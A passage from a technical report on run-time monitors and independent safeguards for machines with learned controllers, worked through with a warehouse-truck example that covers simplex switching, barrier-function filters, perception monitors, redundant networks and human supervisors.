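| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

A truck could therefore use a short field when it moves slowly and a long one when it moves fast. This avoids needless stops in tight spaces, but makes the speed sensor part of the interlock. If the sensor read 1 metre per second when the true speed was 2, the scanner would use a field of 0.8 metres and the truck would hit the person at about 1.9 metres per second. The developers could fit two speed sensors and use the longest field whenever their readings differ.

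### Switching to a simple controller

Software monitors allow more flexible responses than a fixed field. One common design is the simplex architecture, which combines an untrusted controller, a simple trusted one and a switch. It is a form of run-time assurance, which means checking a controller's commands while the machine operates and replacing them when necessary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the general method. For the truck, it could work as follows:

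1. The untrusted controller, which includes the camera network, proposes a command such as "continue at 2 metres per second".
2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the truck by the next check, a tenth of a second later. It uses the scanner's distance reading, not the network's output.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still stop the truck in time from there.
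4. If it could, the switch passes the command to the motor. If not, the backup controller takes over and brakes to a standstill.

The switching boundary has to leave room for recovery, because a monitor that waits until a rule is about to be broken will always act too late. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that currently break no safety rule from the smaller set of states in which the machine can keep satisfying the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

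The truck is in a recoverable state if the gap to the nearest person is at least its stopping distance. Suppose it is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and the gap is 1.9 metres. If the controller commands it to keep the same speed, after a tenth of a second the gap will be 1.75 metres and the stopping distance 1.58 metres, so the monitor accepts the command. If the controller instead commands it to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared from the same position and speed, the gap will be 1.745 metres and the stopping distance 1.76 metres, so the monitor rejects the command.

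Developers can calculate the recoverable states in advance when the machine is simple enough. For a complicated machine, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre before accepting each command. The simulation has to end in a condition the machine can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still. Aircraft cannot stand still, so their designers may use a circle the aircraft can fly safely until someone decides what to do next. Longer simulations let the monitor accept more commands but also make it more vulnerable to errors in the model.

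The backup controller doesn't have to be trustworthy, and may even contain a neural network, provided that the monitor uses simulation to check every manoeuvre the controller proposes and stores the last one that passed. If the next proposal fails, the machine follows the stored manoeuvre. The monitor, its sensor readings and its model of the machine still have to be trustworthy.

The design also needs a rule for returning control. If the monitor returned control as soon as the truck was back inside the boundary, the untrusted controller could accelerate again, and the truck would lurch between driving and braking. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition holds, for example that the truck has stopped and the field has been clear for two seconds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, lists such return rules among the requirements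 for safe switching, along with a justified recoverable region and enough time for sensing and switching delays.

### Altering the command as little as possible

A simplex switch either accepts a command or replaces it completely. A filter can instead make the smallest change to the command that keeps the machine safe, which usually makes the motion smoother. One widely used method relies on a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the machine is from the edge of its recoverable states.

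Suppose the machine's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. Hobbs and colleagues give the condition that the command must satisfy, written here in an equivalent form:

∇h(x) · f(x) + ∇h(x) · g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

| Symbol | Meaning | For the truck |
|---|---|---|
| x | The state of the machine | The usable gap d and the speed v |
| u | The command | Acceleration, from −1 (full braking) to 1 |
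| h(x) | The barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside | 2d − v² |
| ∇h(x) | How h changes as each part of the state changes | 2 for the gap, −2v for the speed |
| f(x) | How the state changes without any command | The gap shrinks at v and the speed stays constant |
| g(x) | How the command affects the state | It changes the speed but not, directly, the gap |
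| α | An increasing function, zero at zero, that sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge | Multiplication by a constant k |

The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall quickly when the machine is far from the edge, where h is large. At the edge, h is zero and the condition does not let it fall further, so the machine cannot cross.

For the truck, the condition becomes −2v − 2vu + k(2d − v²) ≥ 0. Rearranging it gives an upper limit on acceleration:

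u ≤ k(2d − v²) / (2v) − 1

As a rough allowance for the response time, let d be the measured gap minus 0.6 metres. With k set to 1 per second and the truck moving at 2 metres per second, the limits are:

| Measured gap (m) | Usable gap d (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 6 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 4.6 | 4 | 0 (may keep its speed) |
| 3.6 | 3 | −0.5 (half braking) |
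| 2.6 | 2 | −1 (full braking) |

The filter then selects the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed. If the controller proposes gentle acceleration at a gap of 3.6 metres, the filter commands half braking. A simplex switch would do nothing until the gap had shrunk almost to 2.6 metres and then brake fully. With k set to 2, the filter would behave more like the switch and would still let the truck keep its speed at a gap of 3.6 metres.

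The condition is useful only if the machine can always satisfy it. If h were the gap alone, the command would drop out of the formula and the filter would have nothing to adjust, because braking changes the speed immediately but the gap only later. According to *Physical AI*, a filter also needs fresh readings with justified error limits, a corrective action that the machine can carry out, and a fallback when the optimisation fails. On the truck, the fallback could be full braking.

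### The aviation practice for run-time assurance

The standards organisation ASTM has published a framework for such monitors in aircraft, known as ASTM F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general. It describes the components of a run-time assurance system and sets requirements for determining safe boundaries.

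ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for a complex function. Developers may use a function not built to traditional aerospace standards, such as an off-the-shelf product, if the surrounding system keeps the function's behaviour within safe limits. The monitor, the switch and the recovery functions must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment assigns them. ASTM's practice does not appear to override ARP4754A's minimum of level C for a learned function that guards against a Catastrophic failure.

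The architecture allows several recovery functions, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of a prohibited area. Hobbs and colleagues explain that these can conflict, since a climb to avoid a hill might take the aircraft into the prohibited area. One solution is to deal with the most dangerous problem first, which keeps the separate functions simple but may mean breaking the other rule. A single function that handles both problems may find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

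The monitor must also detect when its own inputs are unreliable. The safety-argument template of Bloomfield and colleagues divides a monitor into environmental, health and behaviour guards. On the truck, the environmental guard might check for a wet floor, the health guard for a scanner that has stopped sending data, and the behaviour guard for excessive speed. A monitor that checked only the speed could work perfectly and still miss that the scanner was repeating an old reading of an empty aisle.

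*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, discusses the thinking behind a revision of the practice. The paper includes contributors from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, which suggests serious interest from regulators and industry but does not guarantee that a regulator will approve any particular aircraft that follows the practice.

### Trials around learned controllers

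Römer and colleagues tested a braking monitor on a robot arm working close to a person. Neural networks trained on human demonstrations controlled the arm, producing several movements at a time, which the monitor turned into a path. The monitor repeatedly checked a plan in which the arm followed the path a little further and then stopped along it. The plan passed if the arm could not reach the person before stopping, or if any contact would stay below an energy limit. The calculation allowed for measurement errors and assumed a maximum speed for the person. If the plan failed, the arm carried out the stop from the last plan that had passed.

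The researchers ran each combination of task and network 30 times with the monitor and 30 times without it. A violation means that the arm's state broke the safety rule, whether or not the arm hit anyone.

| Task and type of network | Time in violation, without / with monitor | Task success, without / with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person (diffusion policy) | 67% / 0% | 77% / 80% |
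| Taking blocks from a hand (diffusion policy) | 32% / 0% | 100% / 97% |
| Taking blocks from a hand (SmolVLA) | 41% / 0% | 77% / 80% |
| Feeding (diffusion policy) | 85% / 0% | 63% / 63% |

Every run without the monitor included a violation, and no run with it did. Average task success was almost the same, at 80% with the monitor and 79% without. This is good evidence that a monitor doesn't have to make a learned controller less useful, but weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced. If a person moved faster than the assumed maximum, both the monitor and the measurement could fail. Even with a perfect measurement, 120 runs without a violation would show only that the true rate was probably below 2.5% per run. The measured feeding runs used a printed face, although the researchers separately demonstrated the task with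 a person.

The type of intervention strongly affected how often the network completed its task. On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a control-barrier filter that pushed the arm away from the person. The network completed the task in 43% of runs with this filter, compared with 80% when the monitor slowed the arm along its intended path. The filter often moved the arm into positions that did not appear in the demonstrations, and the network recovered poorly from them. The gap was wider in simulation, where success averaged 4% with the filter and 69% with the braking monitor when neither permitted contact.

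This result suggests that developers should prefer slowing a learned controller to steering it somewhere unfamiliar. It does not count against control-barrier filters in general, since the truck's filter above only brakes. Braking alone cannot get the truck past a stationary obstacle, a limitation left for future work. The truck would stop for an abandoned pallet and stay there until its controller planned another route or someone moved the pallet.

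*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reports a different loss of performance in 180 real-world episodes with a wheeled robot, ten for each combination of controller, filter setting and environment. The filter reduced collisions and improved overall success, but it occasionally slowed the robot so much in crowded areas that it ran out of time. The filter was itself a neural network working from camera images, so engineers could not check all its logic.

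### Monitors with the wrong model

A monitor's guarantee applies to the machine described in its model. In the *Layered Safety* (2026) trials, a four-legged robot had to avoid balls rolling towards it at 1 metre per second from opposite sides. One fast-acting filter failed partly because it looked only a short way ahead and partly because of its model, which left out the robot's input limits and let it reach any commanded velocity immediately. A second filter planned further ahead but updated too slowly. Combining the two gave the highest success rate.

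A truck monitor with the same modelling error would allow for the 0.6 metres before the brakes took hold but not for the 2 metres of braking. It would pass every test that simulated the truck with the same model, but the real truck would reach the person at full speed.

Smaller errors, such as overlooking the wet floor described earlier, can also make the monitor brake too late. A physical margin can compensate for some of these errors. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot that navigated around randomly placed obstacles in ten trials per method. The learned filter's safety value occasionally fell slightly below zero, meaning the robot had crossed the calculated boundary. The robot still avoided collisions because the developers had made the obstacles larger in the filter's calculations than they really were.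 Ten trials are too few to determine how large this margin needs to be.

A margin based on the wettest permitted floor is only valid if the floor and brakes stay within that limit. The truck's monitor could therefore measure deceleration every time the truck brakes. If the measured value fell below the assumed one, the truck would reduce its top speed until someone had inspected the brakes and floor.

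### False stops and disabled interlocks

Staff may switch off an interlock that stops the machine too often. If pallet corners project into the scanner's field and stop the truck five times an hour, and the network fails to brake for a person once in 100 hours, as assumed earlier, staff see about 500 unnecessary stops for every stop that prevents a collision. The truck stops the same way each time, so they cannot tell which stop prevented a collision, and the scanner looks like a nuisance.

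US Air Force engineers had to solve this problem for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. In this case, the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

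In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe this rescue in detail. This single case shows that the system can save a life, but it does not show how often the system succeeds.

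The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. A pilot interviewed during development thought a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. They would then lose its protection, however well it detected real dangers.

To avoid false fly-ups, researchers needed to know when an alert pilot would already have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt uncomfortable. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller margins for low flying, interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. These options suit an aircraft with a trained pilot, but they make less sense for a warehouse truck, because the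 person who wants to disable the scanner may not be the one at risk of being hit.

The truck's developers should also reduce unnecessary stops, but not by making the field shorter than the stopping distance, which would defeat its purpose. Slowing the truck to 1 metre per second near crowded shelves reduces the minimum field from 2.6 metres to 0.8, so fewer pallets will trigger it. A larger outer field could slow the truck before anything enters the inner one. If staff still need an override, it could require a key, limit the truck to walking pace or less, and record each use. A rise in recorded overrides would be a sign that the scanner's real failure probability was increasing.

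### The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine

The Therac-25 accidents show what can happen when developers replace hardware interlocks with software. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the machine to treat cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays. X-ray treatment required a beam current roughly a hundred times higher than electron treatment, with a target and a filter between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the correct equipment into place for each treatment. If the high-current beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

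The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six known patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and several of them died. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against this hazard, but the Therac-25 relied much more on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events.

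In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change made during that time. The screen showed the corrected treatment while parts of the machine remained set for the original one. A later accident in Yakima, Washington, involved a different fault. The software checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero. The counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, so the software skipped the check.

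The Therac-20's software contained a fault like the one in Tyler. The fault blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, but the hardware interlocks prevented an overdose. Years of safe operation were poor evidence that the software was safe, because the interlocks had masked the fault.

Operators had also become used to frequent error messages that had no apparent effect on patients. In Tyler, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which did not explain the danger. The operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. The manufacturer had left software design errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. Its eventual corrections included an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

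## Checking perception, where no simple rule is available

The monitors described so far compare a command with a limit, such as a maximum speed or the distance needed to stop. The truck's camera network produces statements about the world, such as "there is no person ahead", which can't be compared with a limit. To check such a statement, a monitor has to work out independently whether someone is ahead, which is the task that led the developers to use a neural network. Missed people are harder to catch than false detections, because the monitor can examine a pallet that the network has marked as a person but has no marked object to examine when the network misses a picker.

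*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that conventional monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the machine and its surroundings and define the hazards in advance. In computer vision, there is often no straightforward alternative to a neural network, and a safety engineer would learn little from rules about the values inside the network. Developers can still add a different kind of sensor, a plausibility check, a detector of unfamiliar images or a second trained network. Each catches some of the first network's errors, so an assessor needs a way to measure how many.

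### Measuring what a monitor catches

The relevant safety measure is the fraction of the network's hazardous errors that the monitor catches in time. For the truck, a hazardous error is a failure to detect a person in its path early enough to brake. If the network makes one such error every 100 hours and the monitor catches 95% of them, the truck will still hit someone about once every 2,000 hours.

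Engineers should count encounters with people, because image counts can be misleading. Suppose the network misses 100 pickers, each in ten consecutive images, and the monitor flags 950 of the 1,000 wrong images. If the 50 unflagged images are spread across many pickers, the monitor may still flag every picker in time to prevent all 100 collisions. But if they are all ten images of each of five pickers, the truck hits those five people.

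*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the image is familiar. Many researchers instead measure the share of unusual images that a monitor flags, but a monitor can score perfectly on this measure and prevent no collisions. For example, the network may easily detect a picker in a bright yellow raincoat who looks unlike anything in the training set. It may then miss a picker in ordinary overalls, half hidden by a trolley, even though the image resembles hundreds of training pictures. A monitor that flags only the raincoat would catch the unusual image but not the network's error.

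### False alarms when errors are rare

A monitor can catch nearly every error and still be unusable, because correct images vastly outnumber wrong ones. Suppose the network has improved to one wrong image in 10,000. The monitor flags 95% of the wrong images, and also flags 1% of the correct ones by mistake. In a million images, the results are:

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent | Total |
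|---|---|---|---|
| Network is wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Network is right | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if the network gets a share e of images wrong, and the monitor flags a share d of the wrong images and a share f of the correct ones, the share of alarms that are real is:

e × d / (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

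Improving d from 95% to 100% would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

At ten images a second, the truck's monitor would raise about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. A truck that stopped for each one would barely move. The developers could require three alarms in a row before the truck stops. If false alarms were independent from one image to the next, this would reduce unnecessary stops to about one every 28 hours. But an oddly wrapped pallet looks much the same in successive images, so it may trigger three false alarms in a row. Waiting for the third image also takes 0.2 seconds, during which the truck travels 0.4 metres.

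The developers could instead make the truck slow down at each alarm, which would delay it less than stopping. But with an alarm every ten seconds, the truck would run at the lower speed for much of the day, so the company might as well set that speed permanently.

### A different kind of sensor

A different sensor can avoid the recognition problem. The truck's laser scanner only has to detect whether the space ahead is empty, because if it is, no person is there. The monitor's rule again compares a measurement with a limit.

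This catches many errors caused by how things look, such as when a picker wears an unusual coat or an aisle has a broken lamp. The scanner still has blind spots and still stops needlessly for pallets. If the developers try to remove those stops by training a network to recognise people in the scanner's data, the monitor becomes a second learned detector and loses the advantage of a simple rule.

### Plausibility over time and geometry

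If the network detects a picker 5 metres ahead and reports an empty aisle a tenth of a second later, she is probably still there, because she has had almost no time to move. A monitor can store her last position and slow the truck until another sensor confirms that the space is clear, or until she has had time to leave.

Another check uses geometry to test whether a detected object is a plausible size. An object's height in an image is roughly its real height multiplied by the camera's focal length and divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 4 metres should be about 425 pixels high. A detection 100 pixels high at that distance would imply a person 0.4 metres tall, so the network has probably marked something else or misjudged its position. The accepted range of heights must allow for people who are crouching or partly hidden, which lets some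 errors through.

These checks catch flickering detections, sudden label changes and boxes of impossible size. They miss a person the network never detects, because there is no earlier position or box to check. If the network's misses cluster as described earlier, such cases may account for most of the hazardous errors. Dario and colleagues add that consistency checks tend to be specific to one application and require expert knowledge of it. They did not include one in their experiment.

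### Detectors of unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector learns what the training images have in common and flags images that differ from them. This approach is based on the assumption that a network will be reliable on images like those it was trained on and unreliable on others.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how far this idea holds. They used networks trained on three sets of small images. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN contains house numbers. They mixed each normal test set with images of unknown objects, images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, or images that an attacker had modified to cause errors. They tested two types of network, for a total of 54 scenarios.

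The researchers first simulated a perfect detector, which flagged every added image and no normal one. Even this detector missed errors, because the networks also made mistakes on normal images. It missed over 7% of the errors in more than half of the 18 scenarios where the added images showed unknown objects. It did worse on altered and attacked images, and it rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

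The 7% figure probably makes the method look better than it would be in practice, because images of unknown objects made up a large part of those tests and the network was bound to get every one wrong. Suppose a network errs on 5% of familiar images and on every image of an unknown object. If half the images show unknown objects, a detector that flags exactly those images misses about 5% of the network's errors. If only one image in 100 shows an unknown object, the same detector misses about 83%. A warehouse where most days look alike is closer to the second case.

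Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images or the network's actual errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of internal values that the network produces for training images and flags anything outside that range. It caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its score on unfamiliar images could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

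Outside-the-Box improved slightly when the researchers left out the training images that the network itself got wrong. Those images widen the range that the monitor accepts as normal. Without them, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with little change in false alarms.

The 2026 experiment by Dario and colleagues is closer to a real safety function. A network had to find the runway in images from an aircraft on its final approach. The researchers trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. In 20% of the test images, it missed the runway, marked something else, or placed its box around the runway too inaccurately.

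Three monitors worked in sequence. One used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was within the approach region for which the developers had designed the network. Another flagged images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. The last one, a relative of Outside-the-Box, examined values from the network's final layer. The following percentages come from the paper's results:

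| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach region | 23% | 21% | 22% |
| Image appearance | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 11% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected 21% of the images at random would catch about 21% of the errors. The first two monitors therefore did little better than chance at finding errors on this test set, although the approach-region check still helps keep the aircraft within its assessed conditions. The check on internal values did about twice as well as chance. Together, the monitors missed half the errors and wrongly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

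A further test used images degraded by noise, blur, fog or excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the appearance monitor caught every error because it rejected every image. With medium fog, it caught about three-quarters of the errors and wrongly rejected 59% of the images. With medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only about one error in six. Rejecting every image is safe for a truck that can stand still, so the monitor is useful when a camera fails. It offers much less protection against moderate degradation, when the truck would keep driving.

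### A second trained network

Two networks given the same scene can check each other, and the truck could stop if either detects a person. The benefit depends on how often both miss the same person. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures this overlap with "error consistency", which is zero when two systems make errors on the same images only as often as expected by chance.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, used the ordinary correlation between errors, which is 0 if the networks fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection or objects in CIFAR10 photographs:

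| Training data for the two networks | Error correlation, letters | Error correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The same images | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate images | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Changing the networks' structure or how their initial values were set made almost no difference to the correlation between their errors. Training them on separate data helped more, but most of the correlation remained. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) likewise found that errors overlap less as training methods differ more, and the largest difference it considered was training on different datasets. Gottschalk and colleagues found that the errors coincided almost completely on the images about which both networks were most certain, so confidence scores would not have revealed the shared mistakes.

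If both networks fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each truck network misses the person in one approach in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss her in one approach in a million, and the second network would detect her in 99.9% of the approaches where the first missed her. With a correlation of 0.58, both miss her in about 580 approaches in a million, and the second network detects her in only 42% of the approaches where the first misses her. In the earlier formula for the remaining risk, the correlation ρ replaces b, the fraction of errors that defeat both safeguards.

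Adding more networks does not solve the problem. In one experiment, five separately trained networks each misread about 9% of letters. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about six letters in a million, but they were all wrong on about 4 in 100. A majority of the five was right on 92% of letters, barely better than the roughly 91% for one network.

The researchers also tried penalising networks during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty raised a pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

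Giving each network a different view worked better. When five networks each received three-dimensional digits from a different angle, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. This supports using different sensors, but the "sensors" were projections of the same digit, so the experiment does not show how often a real camera, laser scanner and radar fail together.

Testing for low correlation can take about as many approaches as testing the whole system. Suppose the truck is allowed to miss a person in at most one in a million approaches. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes about 3 million approaches without a miss. If the developers could assume that the networks fail independently, they would only need to show that each network misses fewer than one in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 approaches per network. But they would first have to show that the correlation is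 below about 0.001. With Gottschalk and colleagues' method, that takes about 2.7 million approaches even if the true correlation is zero.

A hundred trucks that each approach someone ten times an hour could collect those in about four months. The target is much harder for a car, since the same researchers estimate that direct evidence of better-than-human safety would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled images.

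### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers had the same hope for conventional programs. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out independently. But separate teams can make the same mistake.

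Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

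Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. However, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line.

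Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students disputed the result. They blamed it on casual classroom programming and weak testing, and said their own more disciplined projects had produced very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA project had not tested statistical independence. Counting identical faults was not enough, they argued, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part. It used a development method close to UCLA's and again found that failures were not independent.

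The reply is convincing on independence. The critics may still be right that better development reduces the overlap, but the reply points out that nobody had shown this in a controlled comparison. The critics also argued that a system gives a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors at the same time. This could matter for programs with many possible outputs, since a disagreement can trigger a safe response. It doesn't help when two networks both miss a person, because they give the same wrong answer.

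The question is practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions from one specification.

### What an assessor can credit

A separate sensor that checks for empty space can count as an independent control for the people and conditions it covers. The other checks generally cannot justify a less demanding classification by themselves. If a detector of unfamiliar images misses half the network's errors, nothing intervenes in those cases, so the network's function stays in control category 1 under MIL-STD-882E. A plausibility check likewise doesn't protect people the network never detects. Two networks with strongly correlated errors are not independent enough to split a safety requirement under the automotive rules, so both keep the original safety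 level.

Supporters of diversity can accept all this and still argue that diversity helps when failures only partly overlap, and the disputed experiments support them. According to Knight and Leveson, the average failure rate in their study fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a group of three, about a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. In the NASA study, the rate fell from 0.006 to 0.0002. Bloomfield and colleagues also call diversity a sound principle, but advise developers to weigh it against the added complexity and the extra openings for attackers.

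An assessor can accept this argument as a measured reduction in the failure rate. Suppose the developers collect 60 encounters in which the first network missed a person, and the second network detects the person in 45 of them. That is 75%, but with so few cases they can claim only about 64% with 95% confidence. If the first network misses someone once in 100 hours, they can claim a combined rate of no more than about one miss in 280 hours. This is still thousands of times above the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours for performance level d.

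The claim also depends on how the developers found the 60 encounters. If they looked for disagreements between the two networks, they would have overlooked every person both had missed, and the second network would appear to catch everyone the first had missed. They need another way to establish who was present, such as staged trials or people who review the recordings. Retraining either network can change which people it misses, so the developers would then have to measure the overlap again.

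## Using a human operator as the independent control

A second network adds little assurance because it tends to miss the same people as the first. A person watching the aisle is less likely to share the network's blind spots, because he did not learn to recognise pickers from the same labelled pictures. He may also understand things that no sensor on the truck measures, such as why someone has left a ladder against the racking. But he can look away and reacts far more slowly than a scanner.

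### When a person counts as a control

The "control entity" whose intervention earns credit under MIL-STD-882E can be any human or software authorised to command and control the system, according to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). An assessor can therefore ask the same thing of a supervisor as of a monitor, which is whether he will still work when the learned function fails. Four conditions have to hold:

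- He can learn of the danger from something other than the learned function. A map of the network's detections fails this condition. Video from the truck's camera passes in good light, but a dark aisle hides a picker from both him and the network. A separate ceiling camera would be better.
- He has enough time to notice the danger, understand it and stop the truck before it reaches anyone.
- He has the authority and the means to stop it. The button must work when the radio link is poor, and his employer must not penalise him for unnecessary stops.
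- His other work leaves him enough attention to notice.

The standard's note on displays in control category 2 assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time required for an adequate response. Taken literally, this would give credit to operators who have too little time. The sensible reading is that the time required must not exceed the time available.

The department's guide also says an operator should be able to take control or abort the mission, but only where "appropriate and feasible". A programme could follow that advice and still have an operator who always intervenes too late, so following it does not justify crediting the operator as the independent control.

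Engineers can analyse the supervisor's action as they would any other function. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US services' software safety authorities, lists four failures to consider: a function may not happen, may work badly, may happen out of sequence, or may happen at the wrong time. With the stop button, the corresponding failures are that nobody is at the desk, the supervisor stops the wrong truck, he restarts a truck before checking the aisle, or he presses the button too late.

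### Approval, veto and advice

A person can approve each action, supervise with a veto, or receive advice and act on it. These arrangements support different military control categories and differ in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Control category it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | The truck stays still | 3, if redundant, independent mechanisms also cover every defined hazardous condition; 2 if the informed approver is the only safeguard |
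| Supervises with a veto | The truck carries on | 2, if he has independent information and enough time; otherwise 1 |
| Receives advice and acts on it | Nobody responds to the danger | 2, if he must act immediately; 3, if several redundant, independent mechanisms back up the advice; 4, if nobody has to act to avoid a mishap |

The department's guide calls software that needs an operator's approval "semi-autonomous" and software that an operator can veto "supervised autonomous". MIL-STD-882E also calls its Category 2 "semi-autonomous", but that category covers many systems in which the operator has only a veto, so an assessor should not match the two by name.

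Approval has the safer default, because the truck stays stopped if the supervisor is absent. Its weakness is that the supervisor can start approving requests out of habit. If a truck requests permission to enter an aisle 60 times an hour, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the supervisor sees a dangerous request about once every 17 hours, after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, recommend involving humans because developers can't usefully analyze the code of a learned function. For each task, their method records whether a person can observe the machine, predict its next step and direct it. They apply it to the fictional delivery robots described earlier, whose users can check the recipient visually, cancel a delivery or take manual control. They say that authority to approve the algorithm's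 output is meaningless if the user lacks the knowledge to judge it.

They also suggest that involving a person lowers the function's criticality and makes the code analysis unnecessary. The military matrix doesn't support this for a fatal hazard, because one informed person moves the function only to category 2, where the index is still 1. At Critical severity, the same person would be enough to remove the requirement for code analysis.

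Advice can also be too confusing to use. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines a hypothetical assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If a recommendation takes too long to understand, a controller may start ignoring the assistant, even when it is right, or may accept recommendations without understanding them. A developer therefore can't assume that confusing advice will make people cautious.

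### A time budget for the truck's supervisor

Suppose a remote supervisor has to stop the large truck, travelling at 2 metres per second. The figures below are assumptions for an attentive supervisor with a hand near the button. Timing starts when a picker comes into the camera's view and a warning sounds.

| Step | What happens | Time (s) | Distance travelled (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Video and warning reach the desk | 0.3 | 0.6 |
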